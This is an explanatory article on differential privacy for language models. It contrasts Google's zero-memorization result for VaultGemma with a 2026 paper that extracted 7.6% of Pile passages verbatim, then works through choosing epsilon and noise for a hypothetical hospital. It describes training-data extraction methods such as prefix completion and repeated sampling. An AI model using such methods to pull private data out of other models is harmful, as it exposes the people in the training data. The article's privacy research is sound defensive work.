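VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. Google tested it on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper by Diwan, Wang and Alabi from the University of Illinois, reports a test of the same model on 14,460 passages from a public dataset. The model completed 7.6% of them word for word.

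Before VaultGemma, the Google researchers Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii pretrained T5 with differential privacy in 2022. T5 learns by filling in gaps in a text, and they found that this training task was itself a good defence against memorization, so the effect of the noise was hard to isolate. VaultGemma learns by predicting the next token, which makes extraction tests on it more informative.

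### What Google trained and what epsilon covers

According to *VaultGemma*, the model was trained on the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had assembled for Gemma 2 27B. Google had already filtered out some personal information. It packed the documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each sequence is one privacy unit. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.614. From these settings, the privacy accountant computed epsilon = 2 at delta = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

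If all 13 trillion tokens went into training, they made about 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch, and training used it about four times on average. These figures are estimates because Google has not published the sampling fraction. Dreben's *Two numbers from VaultGemma* lists the fraction among six missing details that outside experts would need to check the epsilon, along with the clipping bound and the version of the accounting software.

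The guarantee for a document can be much weaker than the guarantee for a sequence. Google gave more weight to its better sources by repeating their documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. If a page containing a random seven-digit phone number appeared seven times in the training data, the group guarantee would have an epsilon of 14, and the chance of recovering the number with one guess would be at most 12%, compared with 7.4 in 10 million for a single copy. The full trade-off curve would probably give a much lower limit, but Google published only one pair of epsilon and delta values.

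### A million samples and no match

Google tested VaultGemma for discoverable extraction, using 50-token prefixes and 50-token suffixes. It found no exact matches and no approximate matches within an edit distance of 10%.

Google has used versions of this test since the first Gemma model. For *Gemma* (2024), Google took the first 50 tokens of 10,000 documents from each source. The VaultGemma report compares the model with others only in a chart. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, a news article about the release, gives approximate figures, which the last column shows as matches per million samples.

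| model | share of samples reproduced | matches per million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | about 1% | 10,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.04% | 400 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0005% | 5 |
| VaultGemma 1B | none found | 0 |

Finding no matches in a million random samples puts the true rate below about 0.0003%, at 95% confidence. That is far below the rate for Gemma 2 2B, and VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe. It is much closer to the rate for Gemma 3 1B, at which a million samples would produce five matches on average, and none slightly less than 1% of the time. The lack of approximate matches in Google's test is more informative than the lack of exact ones, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate memorization to be roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization.

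The table also shows that memorization fell by a factor of about 2,000 between Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 without any differential privacy. Google overstates the zero result when it writes on the model's download page that it "strongly validates" DP-SGD pretraining. VaultGemma is also a weaker language model than Gemma 3 1B, and a weaker model correctly completes less text of every kind. Google did not report the same test on an equally weak model trained without noise.

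### What the guarantee predicts

If a passage has a 50-token ending that nobody could guess, such as a long random key, and occurs in only one training sequence, the fixed-string inequality limits the chance that VaultGemma emits the ending to practically delta, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Across a million such passages, the expected number of completions is at most about 0.0001. Epsilon and delta alone therefore predict Google's finding of zero memorization for texts of this kind.

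Most text is easier to guess than a random key, so the guarantee is less predictive for it. Apart from delta, training on a sequence can make a completion at most 7.4 times as likely as it would otherwise be. If models that had never seen the sampled passages completed them correctly once in 100,000 attempts, a million samples would give about ten matches without any leak. Google's result therefore also reflects how rarely a model of this quality correctly guesses 50 tokens of ordinary text.

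If a text occurs in k sequences, group privacy replaces ε with kε and enlarges δ. VaultGemma's published ε and δ give the following limits on the chance of an exact completion.

| sequences containing the text | ending that nobody could guess | ending with a baseline of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.74% |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% |
| 5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | no limit |
| 7 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit |
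| 10 | 0.84% | no limit |
| 12 | 46% | no limit |
| 13 | no limit | no limit |

The published ε and δ give excellent protection for unguessable text that appears up to about seven times in the training data, but none at 13 copies. For text that a model would complete once in a thousand attempts without having trained on it, they provide no useful limit beyond three copies.

Google made much the same point in its announcement of *VaultGemma*, explaining that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally provide one that many sequences contain.

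### The Illinois test

Diwan and colleagues looked for the texts that this guarantee protects least. They started with 15,000 passages from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), all taken from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The organizers chose passages that should be fairly easy to extract. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model trained on the Pile, generates the ending of each passage exactly when given a prefix of some length, and each 50-token prefix has only one continuation in the Pile.

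According to Diwan and colleagues, every passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. They excluded endings that just repeat themselves or already appear in the prefix. Converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokenizer left 14,460, on which they ran the same kind of completion test as Google.

| model | exact | within 10% edits | exact, best of five tries | exact, 75-token ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
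| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported | not reported |

The first two columns of results use greedy generation, and the five-try results use random sampling at a moderate temperature. Five tries raised VaultGemma's rate by 29% and Gemma 2's by about 25%. Diwan and colleagues take this to suggest that DP-SGD gives no extra protection against repeated attempts. This is expected, because DP-SGD adds noise only during training.

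They also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for contact details. Two answers contained information about real people that the researchers could verify online, but they state that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

### Why both results can be true

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the 14,460 passages. If all 14,460 had unguessable endings and each occurred in seven training sequences, the guarantee would allow 0.3 completions on average. If each occurred in ten sequences, it would allow about 120. So if Google computed epsilon correctly, most of the 1,100 completed passages must be partly guessable or occur in more than ten sequences, either of which is consistent with the guarantee.

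One of the examples from Diwan and colleagues is almost certainly a case of heavy repetition. Given the first half of a cryptographic hash, VaultGemma produced the second half. The full hash has 384 bits, so a model not trained on it would produce the correct second half about once in 6 × 10⁵⁷ attempts. VaultGemma must have learned it from its training data. Even allowing for 14,460 attempts, the chance of such a completion is below 1% if the hash occurred in five sequences or fewer. More copies are plausible because the hash belongs to a few lines of code that load a popular JavaScript library, which web developers paste unchanged into their pages. Another completed passage is a block of comments from the template for new iPhone apps.

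So VaultGemma does memorize some text verbatim, in the ordinary sense. Google's sample could easily have missed these passages. If each of the 1,100 passages occurs in 100 sequences, they appear in at most 110,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences. A randomly chosen sequence would then contain one at most about nine times in a million, and a test that uses only 100 of its 1,024 tokens would usually split the text at the wrong point to reveal the memorization.

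Diwan and colleagues attribute the difference to Google's sampling, which they say mostly picks texts that occur once. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because a uniform sample also picks repeated texts, each in proportion to its number of copies. Gemma 2 2B still produced about 400 matches per million on such samples.

It is harder to explain why the gap between the two tests is so much larger for VaultGemma. Moving from random samples to the Pile passages raised the rate for Gemma 2 2B by a factor of about 270, from 0.04% to 10.9%. For VaultGemma the factor is at least 25,000. If it had also been 270, Google would have found about 280 matches instead of none. DP-SGD may have removed most memorization of moderately repeated text but not of text with very many copies, which may be common among the Pile passages and rare in Google's data. That would fit the group-privacy limits.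 But this is a guess, because the samples come from different collections and the 0.04% is approximate.

### Copies, guesses and model size

Nobody outside Google knows whether all 14,460 passages occur in VaultGemma's training data, or how often. Much of the Pile consists of web pages, code and papers, so a large overlap is likely. Google's filters may have removed some passages, and its weighting may have made others more frequent.

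Even the count in the Pile is uncertain. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, which used the same challenge, describes the challenge's passages as "1-eidetic", meaning that each occurs in only one training document. This contradicts the Illinois paper, and the public description of the challenge does not mention a minimum number of copies. A passage that occurs once in the Pile could still occur thousands of times on the wider web.

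There is also no baseline for how many of these passages a similar model would complete if it had never trained on them. The nearest available figure comes from *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues, 2023), which ran the standard completion test on random samples of 1,000 passages from the same 15,000. GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45%, while GPT-2 1.5B, which did not train on the Pile, completed 1.9%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also used GPT-2 as a baseline for Pile text.

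If 1.9% were the right baseline for VaultGemma, guessing would explain a quarter of its completions and memorization the rest. But that baseline could be too high or too low. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, some of which may also be in the Pile, so part of its 1.9% may be memorized, which would make the baseline too high. It could be too low because VaultGemma was trained on a large amount of code and may be better at guessing standard code it has never seen.

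Experiments that removed texts from the training data suggest that the baseline could be much higher. The model that Liu and colleagues retrained still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, and *Train Once, Answer All* reported 74.4% in its replication. Like the Pile passages, the deleted sequences were selected from texts that an earlier model could already produce. However, near-copies in the data explain most of those completions.

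Models rarely complete randomly chosen prose that they haven't seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With endings of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. With endings of 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. A 50-token match on Wikipedia is therefore usually good evidence of memorization. A match is weaker evidence for the Pile passages, because their selection favours boilerplate.

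The third uncertainty is how much of the roughly 30% reduction in memorization is due to DP-SGD. VaultGemma has one billion parameters and Gemma 2 has two billion, and larger models memorize more. In the two GPT-Neo models that Ozdayi and colleagues tested, extraction rose from 16.9% with 125 million parameters to 45% with 1.3 billion, or by about a third per doubling. At that rate, doubling VaultGemma's size would raise its 7.6% to 10.2%, most of the way to Gemma 2's 10.9%. The increase from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 7B implies only about 13% per doubling, which would bring VaultGemma to 8.6%. On these estimates, size explains between about a third and four fifths of the gap.

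Llama 3.2 1B, nominally the same size as VaultGemma, completed 10.7% of the passages, which suggests that size doesn't fully explain VaultGemma's lower rate. But Llama was trained on different data, and nobody has counted how often the passages occur in it. VaultGemma performs only about as well as GPT-2 on general benchmarks, so some of its lower rate may come from being worse at predicting boilerplate.

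### The control that would decide it

Cooper and colleagues argue that any claim of memorization needs a matched comparison. The tester runs the same test on similar texts known to be absent from the training data, and attributes to memorization only what exceeds their rate. The Pile passages are hard to match. Code templates and licences that first appeared after Google collected its data could serve as comparison texts, but they could not be selected in the same way because GPT-Neo could not have memorized them.

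Retraining avoids this problem. Google would delete the 14,460 passages and all their near-copies from the training data, then train a second model with the same DP-SGD settings. The rate at which this model completes the passages is the baseline, and subtracting it from 7.6% gives the part due to memorization. To measure how much DP-SGD reduced memorization, Google would also train a third model of the same size on the full data, without clipping or noise, until it predicted new text about as well as VaultGemma. Each run would be expensive, since VaultGemma's training used 2,048 of Google's specialized chips.

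Google could learn a lot with less work by searching its training sequences for the passages and reporting the completion rate by number of copies. For endings such as hashes and random keys, where the baseline is near zero, the guarantee implies that VaultGemma should almost never complete one that occurs in seven sequences or fewer. Several such completions would point to an error in the accounting or the code. The 7.6% alone cannot reveal such an error, because without the counts it is compatible with any epsilon.

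By early December 2026, Google did not appear to have replied publicly to the Illinois result, and no one seems to have published an independent replication. The abstract of *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026), presents VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale and does not mention the 7.6%. Dreben proposes that developers commit before release to the tests they will accept as evidence. He also notes that established audits with planted canaries need access before training starts, so outsiders can't run them on a finished model.

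## Choosing epsilon for a tolerated attack rate

The ceilings on attack success in the earlier sections are calculated from a given privacy guarantee. Before training a model, a developer can run the same calculations backwards to find how much noise keeps an attack below a chosen success rate.

1. Name the harm, as two or more situations that an attacker wants to tell apart.
2. Choose a privacy unit large enough that those situations differ in a single unit.
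3. Count the units that contain the secret anyway. For a Gaussian guarantee, k copies mean dividing the permitted μ by k.
4. Estimate the baseline, which is the attacker's chance of success without the model.
5. Decide what success rate is tolerable with the model.
6. Solve for μ, and then for the noise.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the second step with a café where one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. If the unit is one purchase, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those two datasets differ by far more than one purchase.

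### One hospital, two epsilons

Suppose a psychiatric hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of 20,000 patients, about 20 notes each. Every note includes the patient's record number, eight digits assigned at random. The hospital makes the patient the privacy unit, so it computes one gradient from all of a patient's notes and clips it. Training takes 500 steps, and each patient is included in each batch with probability 0.2.

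The first harm is that an insurer learns who was a patient. The insurer has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 were patients, and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging 1% of applicants at random would find one of the 100 patients. The hospital decides that it can tolerate two. For a Gaussian guarantee, the largest μ that meets this target is

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.02) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.05 + 2.33 ≈ 0.27.

The second harm is that someone recovers a record number and uses it to log in to the patient portal, which locks after ten wrong guesses. The baseline κ is therefore 10⁻⁷. If the hospital tolerates a success rate of one in a thousand, then

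μ = Φ⁻¹(0.001) − Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁷) = −3.09 + 5.20 ≈ 2.11.

Turning the earlier approximation for μ around gives the noise:

σ = 1 / √(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T))).

This approximation can understate leakage when noise is low, but here σ stays above 2. The approximation gives μ = 1.56 for the image classifier that Gomez and colleagues analysed, with σ = 9.4, and their numerical accountant gives 1.57. The hospital should still run an accountant before training.

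| harm | permitted μ | noise σ | epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| insurer identifies patients | 0.27 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| outsider recovers a record number | 2.11 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| same, with the number also in a relative's notes | 1.05 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

For the same hospital, data and training schedule, epsilon is 1 for one harm and almost 11 for the other. If the hospital trains with the second row's noise, the insurer could find up to 41 of the 100 patients at the same false-positive rate. An attacker who could guess a diagnosis 30% of the time without the model could guess it up to 94% of the time with it, compared with 40% under the first row's noise. A hospital that cares about both harms has to use the first row's noise.

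The choice of unit matters just as much. If the hospital protected single notes, a patient's record number and the evidence of having been a patient would both appear in 20 units, so both values of μ would have to be 20 times smaller.

### The likeliest secret sets the target

Swanberg and colleagues put different secrets on a common scale, the normalized advantage:

(posterior − prior) / (1 − prior).

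The prior is the attacker's baseline chance of success, and the posterior is the chance with access to the model. The advantage is the share of the attacker's baseline uncertainty that the model removes. The largest epsilon that keeps this advantage at or below 0.05 was calculated with delta fixed at 10⁻⁵.

| secret | largest epsilon |
|---|---|
| random nine-digit string | 17.8 |
| name in an Enron email | 2.37 |
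| nine-digit numerical password | 0.25 |

One can reproduce these figures with the posterior-odds bound. If a is the tolerated advantage and p the prior, and delta is negligible, the bound gives

ε = ln(1 + a/((1 − a) · p)).

For p = 10⁻⁹ and a = 0.05, epsilon is 17.8. The other two rows imply a prior of about 0.5% for the most likely name and about 19% for the most likely password. Membership can be treated as a secret with two possible values. At even prior odds, it requires an epsilon of 0.10, while the hospital's record number, with ten guesses, would allow 13.2.

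At a given epsilon, the advantage rises with p, the prior probability of the secret. Random strings all have the same prior, so one calculation covers everybody, but some passwords are likelier than others. At epsilon = 1, the bound on the advantage is far below 0.05 for the median password and 0.24 for the most popular one. A training run has only one epsilon, so if a target is meant to hold for everyone, epsilon has to be low enough to meet it for the person with the likeliest secret.

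The priors are rough. Swanberg and colleagues assumed that password popularity follows Zipf's law, under which a few passwords account for much of the total use. For names, they took 500 passages of Enron email, collected the names in them as candidates, and used GPT-2 to estimate how well each candidate fitted each passage. A coworker who knows who usually writes to whom would do better than GPT-2. If that coworker could guess some name correctly 20% of the time, the epsilon for names would fall from 2.37 to 0.23.

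They also say they chose the threshold of 0.05 arbitrarily, and its effect depends heavily on the secret. For the popular password, it allows the attacker's success rate to rise from about 19% to 23%, but for a random nine-digit string, it allows a rise from one in a billion to 5%, a factor of 50 million. A bank would be very unlikely to accept a 5% chance that an attacker recovers an account number. If it tolerated one in a million instead, epsilon would have to be about 6.9 or less, and a delta of 10⁻⁵ would by itself exceed the tolerated rate. An epsilon of 17.8 is therefore a poor default even for random numbers.

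### Calibrating the noise directly

Developers usually pick epsilon and delta, find the noise scale σ that achieves them, and then translate the pair into attack rates. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) instead choose a false-positive rate and the highest true-positive rate they will accept at that rate, then search for the smallest σ whose full trade-off curve meets that target.

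The method starts from the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio of a training output's probability with the record to its probability without it. The best possible membership test classifies the record as a member when the privacy loss exceeds a threshold. A privacy accountant can compute the distributions of the privacy loss with and without the record, and use them to calculate the test's error rates at every threshold. Computing one curve of these error rates takes about half a second, and a binary search over σ takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

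The hospital can meet its membership target with about 30% less noise if it uses the full curve instead of only the (ε, δ) bound. With the bound alone, it would need e^ε · 1% + δ ≤ 2%, or epsilon = 0.69 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ ≈ 0.19 and σ ≈ 23. With the full curve, σ ≈ 16 is enough.

In simulations of DP-SGD, Kulynych and colleagues could reduce the noise by a factor of up to 3.5 when the target was a maximum advantage. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, accuracy was up to 18.3 percentage points higher at the same guaranteed attack rate. The guaranteed rate is the limit that each method can prove. The model with less noise leaks more than the noisier one would have, but it stays within the limit that the developer chose.

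Calibrating to advantage alone doesn't control how many members an attacker can detect at low false-positive rates. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a target advantage of 0.5, this calibration would let an attacker on some algorithm detect about 30 percentage points more members at a 10% false-positive rate than the usual method would. With Gaussian noise, the increase can be much smaller. They recommend fixing the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, as the hospital did, and keeping the ordinary limit on delta for any algorithm that can fail catastrophically. They leave open which rates a developer should choose and whether a scientific convention such as 5% would satisfy data-protection law.

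### What to publish

A developer who calibrated to one attack still has to describe the guarantee to people worried about other attacks. Gomez and colleagues propose publishing the smallest valid μ and checking how far its Gaussian curve lies from the true one. They call this distance regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the highest possible advantage by at most two percentage points.

A reader can use μ alone to calculate the ceiling on attack success for any false-positive rate or baseline, and can compare values of μ across papers that use different deltas. For example, Gomez and colleagues obtained μ = 2.70 for the algorithm that protects the US census tables, so an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate could detect at most 92% of the people in the data.

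The developer has to compute μ, because outsiders can't recover it from the published epsilon and delta. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any epsilon and any positive delta, some algorithm satisfies that guarantee but doesn't satisfy μ-Gaussian differential privacy for any finite μ. When μ fits the curve poorly, they recommend publishing the curve, or another tight summary, alongside epsilon.

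Many institutions already have rules of thumb for epsilon under pure differential privacy. Kulynych and Honkela calculated which μ allows the same worst-case attack success as a given epsilon, and the answer depends on how rare an event one cares about. An epsilon of 1 matches μ = 0.40 at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only μ = 0.23 at a rate of one in 100,000. They suggest μ = ε/5 as a general rule, which is lower than both, and μ = ε/3 where low-probability events don't matter.

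NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) and said the changes made the draft's language more precise. The 2023 draft treats a guarantee as incomplete without its privacy unit, which in many ways matters more than epsilon, and recommends protecting everything one person contributed by default. Near and Darais consider epsilon up to 1 conservative. They call the evidence for larger values less clear because the effect of those values depends heavily on the situation. They advise comparing epsilons only at equal deltas and publishing all the original parameters so others can repeat the conversion with a different delta.

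For its membership target, the hospital would publish μ = 0.27, equivalent to epsilon = 1.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and state that the guarantee covers adding or removing all of one patient's notes. It would also report σ, the sampling fraction, the number of steps and the accountant it used.

### What the noise costs

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size L, so the noise in the average gradient is σC/L. When σ is large, μ is about q√T/σ, and q is L/N. Substituting gives

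noise in the average gradient ≈ C · √T / (N · μ).

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient while σ is small. Once σ is larger, the batch size cancels out, and a developer can reduce the noise only by finding more data, training for fewer steps or accepting a larger μ. If ten similar hospitals pooled their data and kept the same sampling fraction and number of steps, meeting the strict membership target would require less noise in the average gradient than meeting the loose record-number target does for one hospital, but each step would have to process 40,000 patients instead of 4,000.

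McKenna and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for pretraining in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They found that, for a given amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one and trains on much larger batches. VaultGemma was trained this way. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, over 100,000 steps, which is a very large amount for a model with one billion parameters.

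VaultGemma still performs far below Gemma 3 1B, its counterpart trained without differential privacy. In Google's published results, VaultGemma correctly answers about 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B answers about 40%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, VaultGemma scores 39% and Gemma 3 1B scores 62%.

DP training also seems to reduce factual accuracy in longer texts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A second model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

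| model | AI articles | science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

GPT-J's pretraining data predates these articles, so the gain from 32.9% to 37.7% shows how much it can learn about AI products from fine-tuning. The gain disappeared at epsilon = 8. On the AI articles, the drop from no privacy to epsilon = 16 was not statistically significant, but the other drops from private fine-tuning were significant. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had not seen the articles.

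The automatic checker often disagreed with human raters about whether the source supported a claim, but both found fewer supported claims when the model was trained with differential privacy. Among the better texts about AI, raters found 54% of claims supported for the model without privacy and 32% at epsilon = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues think that noise flattens the model's next-token probabilities and shifts some probability to wrong answers. Fine-tuning at either epsilon did not measurably damage the knowledge GPT-J gained in pretraining. On many science topics, the private model predicted the real article better than the ordinary model did, as measured by perplexity, but wrote a less accurate article. A hospital that checks only perplexity, the usual measure of language-model quality, could therefore miss the loss of accuracy.

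They also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At epsilon = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. At epsilon = 13 and 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times. These thresholds are approximate because the experiment had only five facts at each frequency. The noise doesn't depend on whether a fact is sensitive, so a setting that lets a model learn a drug interaction from 50 notes can also let it learn a phone number that recurs in 50 notes.

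### How much to loosen

Swanberg and colleagues warn that their bounds rest on strict assumptions and are not a blanket reason to weaken safeguards, for example by choosing epsilon = 10.7 instead of 1. They name false confidence and policy misuse as the main risks of their work. A developer could cite a low attack rate to justify weaker protection, and the drawbacks of a small epsilon make this tempting.

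Their warning applies more to the second way of reducing noise than to the first. The first, using the full curve instead of one pair, keeps the same target and replaces a loose proof with a tight one, so there is little objection to it when the algorithm is DP-SGD and the accountant is sound. The second, replacing membership with record numbers as the target, means choosing to leave membership exposed, and it makes the guarantee depend on estimates that may be wrong.

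Suppose the hospital actually issued its record numbers in order of admission. An attacker who knows roughly when someone was admitted might narrow the possibilities to 1,000, so ten guesses have a baseline success rate of 1% instead of one in ten million. The ceiling on recovery then rises from 0.1% to 41% if the noise was calibrated for record numbers, but is only 2% if it was calibrated for membership. The hospital can't correct the calibration after it has released the model.

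The secrets for which a large epsilon is acceptable are random strings in a fixed format, and a simple filter can find and delete most of them before training. The sensitive information left in the notes is mostly diagnoses, names and family circumstances, which are harder to filter and much easier to guess. For these, the calculation gives an epsilon close to the one for membership inference. A large epsilon is therefore hardest to justify for the text that most needs DP-SGD to protect it.
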